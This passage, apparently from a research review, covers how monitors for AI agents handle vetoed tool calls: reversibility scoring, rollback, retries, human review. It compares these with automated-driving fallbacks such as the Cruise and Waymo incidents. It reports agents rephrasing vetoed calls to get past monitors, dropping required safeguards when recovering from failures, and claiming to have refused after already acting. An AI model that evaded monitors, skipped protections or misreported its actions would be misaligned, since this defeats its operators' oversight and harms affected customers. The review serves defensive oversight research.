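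Trofimov and Novikov also examined 98,291 tools on public servers. They found that the protocol's annotations couldn't fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule out these failures, such as a reliable way to check whether an earlier call took effect.

Rollback is also rare in research on agents with long-term memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and reports that mechanisms for reversing outside effects are rarer still. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes one design that deals with outside effects, TaskVM, for agents that use graphical interfaces. Before a rollback, TaskVM shows the user which completed steps it can't compensate for, so the user doesn't mistake a partial undo for a full one.

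### POLAR's search for a way back

A monitor can look for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one, instead of assigning each tool to a class. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. For every tool that changes something, a person records how its effect can be reversed, with a weight *w* for confidence in that record.

| How the effect can be reversed | Score |
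|---|---|
| Another tool undoes it exactly | *w* |
| The tool can undo its own effect under a stated condition | *w* if the condition is true, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, at a loss *l* | *w* · (1 − *l*) |
| Not at all, because the call uses something up | 0 |
| Not at all, because the effect leaves the system, as an email does | 0 |

When the agent proposes a call, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls made so far. It then looks for a reversing step for each proposed call, starting with the last. The score of the whole sequence π is that of its weakest step:

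φ(π) = min φ(*u*) over all steps *u* in π

POLAR vetoes the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to change a passenger's flight, and changing it back would cost the difference in fare. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the call goes through. With a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The table shows four of the models on airline and retail tasks. A score of 1 would mean the agent completed every task.

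| Agent | Airline, without → with POLAR | Retail, without → with POLAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 |

POLAR helped the weaker agents on airline tasks and hurt the stronger ones. In retail, it most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are ordinary customer requests. With GPT-OSS, it blocked the return tool 150 times.

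Another test by Kang and colleagues casts doubt on whether searching for a way to undo changes caused the airline gains. They ran POLAR with only exact inverses enabled. The airline has none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised Qwen3 8B's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may benefit simply because a monitor stops it from changing things. POLAR also never carries out the reversing sequence, so the tests don't show whether the sequences would work. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or acceptable, so POLAR's rates of false blocks and misses are unknown.

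### A cost that better planning can't remove

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes the instructions while the agent is working. They sort actions into four classes by what it costs to reverse one that conflicts with the new instructions:

- An idempotent action, such as reading a file, changes nothing and costs nothing to reverse. (The term usually describes any action that has the same effect however often it is repeated.)
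- A reversible action, such as creating a file, costs as much as its exact inverse.
- A compensable action, such as booking a ticket, has an unavoidable cost, such as a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible action, such as a settled payment, makes it impossible to meet the new instructions fully.

Zhai and colleagues call this the Irreversibility Cost Principle, and it follows directly from the definitions. A better model or planner can avoid a mistaken action but can't make it easier to reverse, so developers have to change the tools to do that. Zhai and colleagues recommend adding functions that compensate for an action, making actions reversible by default, and moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

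They also derive a measure of how hard a task is to revise. If ρ is the share of the task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, they claim that a run of *n* steps contains on average at least (1 − ρ)·*n* actions with unavoidable costs. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If the order query is the only one of the shop's four tools that is idempotent or reversible, ρ is 0.25, and the formula gives an average of at least 7.5 such actions in ten calls. An agent that mostly looks up orders would take far fewer.

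Zhai and colleagues tested a rollback method that keeps the work done before the first conflicting action, compensates for the work from that point on, and then makes a new plan. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and simulated tools, the method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as a complete restart (3.17). An agent that read the new instruction and carried on scored 2.78. The rollback method discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps, compared with 11.4 for the restart.

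### Classifying the shop's tools

The table applies two of these schemes to the shop's agent.

| Call | Reversibility Classes | *Revisable by Design* | Change that would make recovery easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query an order | R0 | Idempotent | None needed |
| Pay a refund | R3 if recovery needs the customer's help | Irreversible once settled | Hold the payment for a day |
| Send an email | R4 | Compensable with a correction | Keep it in an outbox for ten minutes |
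| Delete a column | R4 without a copy, R1 at best with one | Irreversible without a backup | Rename the column first and delete it later |

A shop usually corrects a mistaken charge with a refund, but to correct a mistaken refund it has to ask the customer for the money back, and may not get it. If the shop held each refund for a day, the agent or a member of staff could cancel it during that time, but honest customers would wait a day longer.

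The schemes treat email differently because they count different effects. Zhai and colleagues consider a correction adequate compensation, which is reasonable if the email gave the wrong delivery date but not if it disclosed another customer's address. POLAR gives every outgoing message a score of 0, so it would block harmless emails along with harmful ones.

The migration shows why labelling the tool isn't enough. Adding an empty column is easy to reverse until someone uses it. Deleting a column is R1 only if the shop has a complete copy, the agent can restore it without an administrator, and nobody outside has acted on the changed data. Even then, restoring the whole database at noon would erase every order since the copy was made. Renaming the column keeps its contents, so if the nightly program fails, staff can change the name back without losing the new orders, although they may still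 have to repair whatever the program left unfinished.

### Testing undo procedures while others work

Independent raters could first classify the tools to test whether people agree on the classes. They would all need the same description of what each tool does, who may undo its effects, and whether outsiders count as having seen those effects. They would have to rate the tools before discussing them.

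Researchers would also have to run the undo procedures, because agreement wouldn't prove that they work. They could take a random sample of calls labelled R1, execute them on a realistic copy of the shop's systems, and let other people keep working there. They would then undo each call with the agent's own credentials and check that the mistake is gone and the later work is intact. Even if all 300 of 300 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Waghmare and Sufi made their later edits one at a time, so they didn't test what happens when a colleague saves a change between the monitor's check and the restoration.

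Showing that reversibility is a useful basis for a veto would require a separate trial. The same agent could work under a reversibility monitor, a plain read/write rule and a monitor that blocks nearly every change. People who don't know which monitor is active would label the proposed calls as harmful or acceptable. If the reversibility monitor stopped no more harm than the others at the same false-block rate, searching for an undo would not have improved the decisions. Emails can't be undone, so for those the shop could measure how many mistakes staff catch while the messages wait in the outbox.

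## Minimal-risk manoeuvres in automated driving

An automated vehicle that can't continue its trip needs a safe way to end it, because a crash can't be undone. The backup controller for the car approaching a wall only had to brake, but on a motorway, a car that stops in the fast lane may avoid one collision and cause another. Standards bodies and regulators have therefore had to define when a car should abandon its trip, what it should do next and where it should end up.

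### Fallback, condition and manoeuvre

The usual vocabulary comes from *SAE J3016* (2021), SAE International's standard on levels of driving automation. A fallback is the response when a failure affects the driving or the vehicle leaves the conditions its makers designed it for. A person can respond by taking over the driving or stopping the car. An automated system responds by bringing the car to a minimal-risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) calls this automated response a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

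The requirement to stop is fairly new. The earlier definition in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) refers only to "a condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Neither definition sets a limit on the remaining risk, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised the term as ambiguous. A car stopped on a blind bend may be in a minimal-risk condition, despite the high risk, if every other option was worse.

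The level of automation determines who must be able to perform the fallback. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that a Level 3 car may pull onto a free shoulder by itself but still need its user where there is no shoulder. A Level 4 car must reach a minimal-risk condition without help.

### Triggers and braking under UN Regulation No. 157

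United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It uses the term "minimum risk manoeuvre" and gives two triggers:

- The system asks the driver to take over, and the driver doesn't respond.
- The system or the vehicle has a severe failure, such as a failed control unit, a loss of power, faulty brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure.

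A single failed sensor counts as a severe system failure only if something else also makes it unsafe to continue. The system responds differently, with an emergency manoeuvre, when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared could not prevent an imminent collision. The proper response in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is closer to the emergency manoeuvre, because it also protects against a collision with a particular road user.

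If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds after its request before starting the manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it may start at once. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so that following drivers have time to react. It may brake harder for a very short time, for instance to alert the driver with a jolt, or after a severe failure.

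At 130 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car braking at this limit needs 163 metres and 9 seconds to stop. If it first waits 10 seconds for the driver to take over, it travels another 361 metres. The system must therefore keep driving safely for about half a kilometre after it requests a takeover.

### From a straight stop to the nearest parking space

ISO's standard sets requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of a proposal for UN guidance, gives more complex examples, such as stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space.

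| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | The car may leave its lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering and lane detection | Traffic may hit the stopped car from behind |
| Shoulder stop | The same, plus sensing to the front, side and rear | The car may hit somebody while changing lanes |
| Drive to a safe place | Nearly the whole driving system | The fault may get worse on the way |

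A manoeuvre that achieves more needs more of the car's components to be working. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault, which might continue to the hard shoulder, and a car with a damaged lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), which might have to halt immediately.

The safest manoeuvre depends on the surroundings as well as the fault. A shoulder may be full of stopped cars or end just ahead. Regulation No. 157 therefore allows a lane change during the manoeuvre only if it can be expected to minimise the risk given the traffic, the weather and the state of the system. The regulation also allows a car to use the system above 60 kilometres per hour only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

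Its rules for these lane changes require the car to sense traffic far behind it. If the sensors detect no vehicle behind in the target lane, the car must assume that one is approaching just beyond their range. In an ordinary lane, the assumed speed is the speed limit plus 30 kilometres per hour, up to a maximum of 160. On a hard shoulder, it is 80 kilometres per hour or the car's own speed plus 40, whichever is lower. The lane change should not force the assumed vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared.

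The table shows how far behind it a car must be able to see on a motorway with a 130 km/h limit, if the other driver starts braking after 0.4 seconds and the gap must never fall below the distance the car covers in half a second. Half a second is the regulation's value for moves towards a slower lane or the shoulder.

| Speed of the car | View needed to enter a slower lane | View needed to enter the shoulder |
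|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 124 m | 15 m |
| 30 km/h | 195 m | 25 m |

A car in the right-hand lane of a German motorway could reach the shoulder even with poor rear sensors, but a car further left would first have to cross a lane of fast traffic. Braking early can make this harder, because a slower car needs to see further behind it. If its sensors reach only 150 metres, the car can enter the slower lane at 60 kilometres per hour but not at 30. The planner therefore has to choose the stopping place before the car slows too much, much as the water tank's shield had to account for the next three seconds before opening the valve.

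### Separate sensing and power

A fallback has to keep working after the failure that triggers it. If the main computer loses power at 130 kilometres per hour, another computer has to brake the car for the next 9 seconds, and steer if the road bends. That computer, the brakes and the steering therefore need a second power supply. The car also needs power after it stops, because the proposed UN guidance calls for it to apply the parking brake and suggests hazard lights.

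A backup program should also have its own sensors, because if mud covers the main camera, a backup that uses the same camera will not find the lane either. The second set of sensors can be much simpler than the first, since the backup may only have to keep the car in its lane until it stops. Like a monitor's second source of facts, the second set should fail for different reasons from the first.

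Separate parts add cost and can fail unnoticed because the car seldom uses them. Regulation No. 157 requires the system to check continuously for failures and to check the range of its sensors. If a car detects that its backup power has failed, it should end the trip while its main system still works.

### The UN rules of 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contain identical requirements, because the two underlying agreements have different member countries. UN officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

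The new rules replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and rely less on fixed tests. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Manufacturers therefore have more freedom to choose a fallback but have to justify their choice.

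Regulators have not settled what makes a stopping place acceptable. In April 2026, SAE pointed out in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a car that reaches one in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users on the way there. In July, the working group removed text about the stopping place from its draft guidance and, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, deferred the question of what to do when a stopped car's position contributes to a collision. Regulators expect to adopt the guidance in March 2027, and draft amendments from the next phase of work are due by January 2029.

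### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order, the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again.

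Pulling over after a collision is often sensible because it clears the lane for other traffic. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent, hired by Cruise's lawyers to investigate, found that the car had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact and so chose to pull over. The brakes, steering and power all worked, and the car carried out the manoeuvre, but it was the wrong one because the software had misidentified the collision.

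Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. It said in its recall report that the collision-detection software could make a car pull over when it should stay where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise updated the software to keep the car stationary in such cases.

The car ended in a stable, stopped condition, so a test that checked only the final state would have counted the fallback as a success. SAE later identified this gap in the UN's reporting rule, although a crash with an injury would normally have to be reported for other reasons. A better test would also measure the harm during the manoeuvre and compare it with the harm from staying put.

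### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's public account of the outage, a car sometimes also requests confirmation from remote staff that it may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for a response and added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back in groups.

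Each of these requests was cautious and reasonable on its own, but there were too many of them. Waymo had introduced them early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. A team of fixed size can answer only so many requests a minute. Suppose, using invented figures, that the limit is 40 and the staff normally receive 10. If an outage raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 10 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits 5 minutes.

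A car waiting for an answer may still be able to drive, so waiting is not the same as a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but the effect on the drivers behind it is similar. A stopped car can also block a fire engine, which a city may need during a power cut. Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This reduces the number of requests, but other widespread events, such as a flood or a mobile network failure, could produce a similar surge.

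### Four conditions for a fallback

The Cruise car's fallback worked mechanically, and Waymo's cautious procedure usually worked for one car at a time. Together with the UN requirements, the two cases suggest that a fallback has to meet four conditions.

A minimal-risk manoeuvre must be available after the failure that triggers it, and so must the brakes, power and people it depends on. If a car needs a remote worker's answer to get out of a junction, that worker is part of the fallback, and the car needs another safe option for when nobody answers in time.

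Engineers must have tested a minimal-risk manoeuvre in the conditions in which the car will use it. A pull-over that works on an empty test track may fail when a person is under the car. Testers can cut the power, cover a sensor or put a dummy on the ground, and they should do so during the manoeuvre as well as before it. They can't try every combination, so a good test programme would concentrate on those in which the manoeuvre itself could injure somebody.

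No single fallback is always safe, so the car also has to check which one suits its current state when it needs one. After hitting a pedestrian, a car should stay where it is, but a car stopped on a railway crossing should move if it can. Designers have to decide beforehand which mistake would be worse if the car can't determine which situation it is in.

A minimal-risk manoeuvre must also be safe when many vehicles perform it at once. Fifty taxis stopped in their lanes around a hospital could delay ambulances, even though one would only be a nuisance. Tests of single cars can't reveal this problem, so an operator has to simulate the whole fleet losing working traffic lights, its network connection or its remote staff at the same time. The operator can then limit how many cars stop on the same road, or call some back before they all need help.

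## What an agent should do after a tool call is vetoed

Most monitors for agents have no equivalent of a pull-over manoeuvre. They refuse a call, and what happens next depends on the agent and on what its earlier calls left unfinished. In Ray's basic model, a blocked call counts as harmless because it never takes effect, but an earlier call may have started something that only the blocked call would have completed.

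A fallback action is what happens in place of the vetoed call. Developers can choose from six:

| Fallback action | What it needs | When it is safe | Closest driving manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nothing | Every system is already in a state where it can remain | A straight stop, wherever the car happens to be |
| Return an explained error and allow one retry | A reason the agent can act on, and a check of the new call | The task can wait a few seconds, and the agent isn't following an attacker's instructions | Staying in lane after a rejected lane change while the planner looks for another gap |
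| Substitute a safer call | A replacement that somebody wrote and tested beforehand | The replacement fits the steps before and after it | Braking when the controller asked to accelerate |
| Ask a person | A reviewer with enough time and information | The task can wait for the answer | Asking the driver to take over |
| Roll back | An inverse or a saved copy for each step, and permission to use it | Nobody has built on the changes | Giving up an overtaking manoeuvre and returning to the lane |
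| End the run | Software outside the agent that can clean up and report | The clean-up leaves every system stable | Driving to a parking space and switching off |

Doing nothing after a veto means the monitor drops the call and nobody cleans up. Ending the run is more orderly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent that can't finish report what it completed, explain why it stopped, suggest next steps, and save its state so someone can resume the task.

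### A migration that stops at step three

Suppose the shop's database stores amounts in euros and the shop wants to store them in cents. The agent runs the migration as five tool calls, and each takes effect immediately:

1. Lock the orders and refunds tables so that nobody else can change them.
2. Multiply every price in the orders table by 100.
3. Write the refund amounts in cents to a new column and delete the old column.
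4. Switch the shop's software from euros to cents.
5. Release the lock.

The monitor vetoes step three because the step deletes a column and nobody has saved a copy of the refunds table. The rule is sensible, but a lamp that cost 40 euros now has a price of 4,000 in one table, the other table is still in euros, and the lock is stopping the shop from taking orders.

If the monitor does nothing more, the shop loses sales until somebody notices. If the lock has a time limit, things get worse when it expires. The software still works in euros, so it reads the lamp's price as 4,000 euros, and the rule that caps refunds at the order price would approve a refund of 400 euros. Doing nothing is the worst of the six options here because the lock stays on and the prices stay wrong. It is worse than allowing the vetoed call, which would have lost no data if the script was correct.

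If the error message includes the reason for the veto, the agent learns that a copy is missing, saves one and proposes step three again. The migration can then finish within minutes, which is the best outcome for the shop. If the second attempt also fails, the shop needs another fallback.

The monitor could instead substitute a version of step three that adds the new column and keeps the old one. This works only if somebody foresaw the problem and wrote the substitute. A substitute that skipped step three would be dangerous, because step four would then make the software read a 40-euro refund as 40 cents.

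An engineer could approve or correct the step, but the lock stays on until the engineer answers, which could take hours at three in the morning.

To roll back, the shop divides the order prices by 100 and then releases the lock. While the lock is on, nobody else can change the tables, so the rollback restores them exactly. If the shop released the lock first, a new 40-euro order could arrive before the division, which would then reduce its price to 40 cents.

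Ending the run helps only if something cleans up first, because shutting down the agent alone would leave the shop in the same position as doing nothing.

After a veto, the agent should retry once, roll back if the retry fails, and only then ask a person or end the run. If the agent rolls back before asking, an engineer can wait until morning to answer. Similarly, a car that needs remote help should pull onto the shoulder before asking for it, if it can.

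### AgentVisor's structured exceptions

AgentVisor, the monitor that never sees raw outside content, has a detailed form of the explained error. When a call fails one of its three checks, the agent receives an exception with five fields:

- the type of check that failed
- the rule that the call broke
- the reason why the call conflicts with the instructions, the request or the history
- the conditions that a new call must meet
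- the goal that the agent may still pursue.

A monitor for the migration could use the same format. It would list the missing copy as the reason for the veto, require a copy before any deletion, and state that the agent may still convert the refunds to cents.

Ying and colleagues tested AgentVisor with and without the retry. When it only blocked calls, agents completed none of the legitimate tasks in attacks by the user and 13.33% in attacks through outside data. When it also returned exceptions that let agents retry, they completed 85.56% and 66.67%. The test exaggerates the weakness of plain blocking, because in attacks by the user, the legitimate task and the attacker's task come in the same message, and a block rejects both.

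Allowing more than one retry helped little. In attacks through outside data, a second retry raised completion from 73.21% to 74.50% and a third to 74.85%, but they took 1.45 and 1.90 times as long as a single retry. The share of successful attacks stayed at 1.73%. One retry therefore seems a reasonable limit. For a call that deletes data, though, the shop shouldn't run the revised call unchecked, as AgentVisor does.

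Explaining a veto can also help an agent get around the monitor. *KAIJU* (2026) points out that an agent that sees why a call failed can rephrase it, try other tools, or probe the policy's limits. KAIJU's agents therefore get only a generic error. *SHE* (2026) describes agents whose instructions forbid them to retry a blocked action through another tool or route.

Explaining a veto can help an agent get around some rules more than others. If the rule requires a saved copy, an agent that knows this still has to save one. If a language model judges the call, the explanation may reveal which wording would get a harmful call approved. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses two kinds of feedback. One is a request to revise the plan, and the other is an instruction to call no more tools and explain to the user why the agent can't comply. The second suits a task that is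 harmful as a whole, but the monitor has to recognise when that is the case.

### Recovery paths that drop a protection

An agent that looks for another way to finish may leave out a safeguard that the original plan included. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Detour Is the Danger* by causing failures in services that backed up files before changes, scanned documents before uploads, or checked access rights before database queries. These were faults rather than vetoes, but the agent's position is similar because a step has failed and it must decide how to continue.

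Seven models worked on 12 kinds of task. When faults targeted the protective service, agents dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%), compared with 9 of 247 when faults were placed at random. Agents still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a test that checked only the result would have counted most of them as successes. Agents also acted without a required protection in a third of the runs that had no faults.

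Telling the agent about the failure was not always enough. In a second experiment with four models, agents kept planning unprotected steps in 68 runs after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing. A monitor therefore needs to check whatever the agent proposes next, even after the error has been explained to it.

ARGUS, the defence that Ma and colleagues propose, attaches each requirement to an effect instead of a particular tool. For example, an agent may upload a file only if a scan covers the file's current contents, whichever upload tool the agent uses. In the migration, a rule attached to deleting the column would still apply if the agent tried a different database tool.

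ARGUS can test an alternative plan on copies of the files before the plan runs. It rechecks the requirements immediately before each effect. If a step fails, ARGUS stops the remaining steps and reports how far the plan got.

In 864 further runs, agents lost a protection 97 times without a defence and never in the 576 runs with ARGUS's checks. Any gate that works correctly should prevent these losses, so the completion rates are more informative. When faults were present and the gate only blocked calls, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also told it what was missing and how to recover, it finished 21 of 33 safely. The same guidance raised DeepSeek Flash from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while DeepSeek V4 Pro finished almost all its tasks with blocking alone.

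ARGUS keeps the protections in place, but it doesn't repair the state a stopped plan leaves behind. If it stopped the migration at step three, the tables would still be locked, even though its report would be accurate.

### How coding agents respond to denied permissions

Many agents get no explanation when the operating system refuses an action. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks under three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, the agents could reach only approved internet domains, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. They discovered each limit through an ordinary error message. The table shows the results for the 82 tasks that the paper showed to be solvable at that level.

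| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 denied requests. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna on two of the tasks at the strictest level. The median cost had roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling a missing tool from its source code. The policy allowed this, so it was legitimate persistence rather than evasion. Persistence helped in one task, where the success rate stayed at about 84%, but not in the other, where it fell from 90% to 29%.

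Seven more tasks had no solution the policy allowed, so agents could only waste time and money on them. Since agents seldom stop by themselves, the monitor needs its own limit, such as auto mode's rule of turning to the user after repeated blocks.

### Agents that act and then claim to have refused

An agent that stops may give a false account of what it has done. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a small change, such as a contradictory instruction or a failed tool, means it should refuse or ask for clarification. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

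In the tasks where the agents should have held back, the runs ended in four ways:

| Behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without a clear refusal or question | 17.8% |
| Acted and didn't refuse | 19.7% |
| Acted and then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last group is small, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 behaved this way in about a tenth of the tasks that involved changing something. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. This would have left the customer without a flight.

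The percentages are a good reason not to rely on the agent's own account, though they don't show what agents do after a veto, because no monitor vetoed anything in these tests. The shop's agent might report that it refused the migration when it had already multiplied every price by 100. The final report should therefore list the completed calls from the application's log. An agent that stops without reporting anything is also a problem, because nobody will know that the lock is still on.

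### Who carries out the rollback

A rollback consists of further tool calls, which a monitor could also veto. Someone who sees a request to change every price in the orders table, without knowing that it is a rollback, might well refuse it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy authorising an action should also authorise the step that reverses it.

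If the shop suspects a prompt injection and withdraws the agent's credentials, the agent can no longer release its own lock, and a separate program with its own credentials would have to do it. According to the POLAR paper, another team's system, STRATUS, has an undo agent that keeps a stack of the actions taken and can reverse them. Another system, SagaLLM, prompts a language model for the reversing call and its arguments, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may invent them. The shop could avoid this by recording the exact reversing call before each step runs.

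Permission to undo something can also expire. In scripted tests, an early version of ARGUS accepted all 112 operations whose authorisation had lapsed or changed, while a version that rechecked authorisation rejected all of them. Rejecting a new payment is right in such cases, but rejecting a rollback step could leave a lock in place. *Always-On Agents* found no work that tests how well agents can roll back external effects once their authority has lapsed.

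The program must also know which changes were made before it undoes them. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an error message doesn't prove that a call had no effect. If step two of the migration had timed out, the prices might be in euros or in cents. Dividing them by 100 without checking could change a lamp's price from 40 euros to 40 cents.

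Developers can avoid much of this by delaying the real changes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's local changes in a separate copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. The system checks the task as a whole, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all. It intervened in time in all 45 test tasks that led to a policy violation when run normally, while checks based on existing defences did so in 14. Because all the tasks involved violations, they don't show how often the system blocks acceptable work, but it didn't noticeably reduce agents' success on two ordinary benchmarks.

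If the shop staged its migration like this, a veto at step three would leave the live tables untouched, so doing nothing would be safe. But once Cordon has released an email, it can only keep a record for a later correction.

### When many agents ask at once

When nothing else fits, the agent's natural choice is to ask a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how major platforms let an agent pause, present the decision to a person and resume after a recorded answer. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also lets the person change the call's parameters. But the person has to see more than the call. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a real safeguard only if they can independently see what is happening in it. An engineer who saw only the text of step three wouldn't know that the shop had stopped taking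 orders.

People also get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability depends on the number of requests ℓ so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request. If C is 25, the reviewer catches only a fifth of the dangerous actions from the 65th request onwards. On a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones when it received every action. When it received only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the monitor approved some of those itself.

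Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and wasn't measured in real people. Anthropic's study supports the direction of the result, since its testers refused fewer dangerous commands after more than 50 prompts. An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

Delay can do harm even if the reviewer never tires. Suppose a software company runs the same migration for 60 shops one night, and the monitor vetoes step three in all of them. If the one engineer on call needs five minutes for each, the last shop stays locked for five hours. The same kind of backlog held up Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

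*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing or pausing an agent is safe only if it isn't holding a lock, so each migration should roll back before it joins the review queue.

### The six actions against the four driving conditions

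A car's fallback must be available after the failure, tested in realistic conditions, suited to the current state, and safe when many vehicles use it at once. The table applies these four requirements to the six actions.

| Fallback action | Available after the veto? | What should testers try? | When does it not suit the state? | What if many agents do it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Always | A veto at every step of a task | When a task is half finished | Locks and unfinished changes accumulate |
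| Explained error, one retry | If the agent still works and is trustworthy | Repeated failures and hostile text | When even a short wait does harm | Retries add load to the models and the monitor |
| Safer call | If somebody has prepared one | The steps that follow the substitute | When later steps need the original result | All the substitutes may depend on the same service |
| Ask a person | If a reviewer is free | Known bad requests among ordinary ones | When the task can't wait | The queue grows and reviewers tire |
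| Roll back | If copies, inverses and permissions still exist | An undo while other people are working | When others have acted on the change | One agent's undo may erase another's work |
| End the run | If something else can clean up | A sudden loss of the agent or its credentials | When nobody has stabilised the systems | Staff inherit many unfinished tasks |

None of the six options meets all four conditions for every task, so the monitor needs a rule for choosing among them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian base the choice on what the agent lacks. If it lacks a piece of information, it asks the user for exactly that. If it can't confirm a fact, it makes one limited check and then hands over to a person. If it lacks authority, it explains the consequences and asks for approval.

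In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, their method blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and remained usable in 75% to 92% of authorised ones. But the method chooses a response according to the reason for the veto, and the migration example shows that the choice must also depend on what earlier calls have left unfinished. Even if the missing piece is an engineer's approval, waiting for it could cost the shop a night's sales.

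### Testing for a general trusted backup

Braking works as a general backup for a car because the envelope keeps the car in states where braking works. None of the six actions is a general backup for all digital work. Doing nothing fails in the migration, a rollback can't recall an email, and a person may not answer in time. If a general trusted backup exists, it must be a fixed procedure that combines several actions, such as retrying once, rolling back whatever it can, writing a report from the log and then asking a person.

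Researchers could write such a procedure and test it on tasks and tools chosen by other teams. The procedure would receive only standard information about each tool, such as its inverse and whether its effects leave the system. The researchers would run each task on a realistic copy of the systems while other people worked there, repeating it with a veto at a different step each time. In some runs they would also withdraw the agent's credentials, remove the reviewer or veto a hundred tasks at once.

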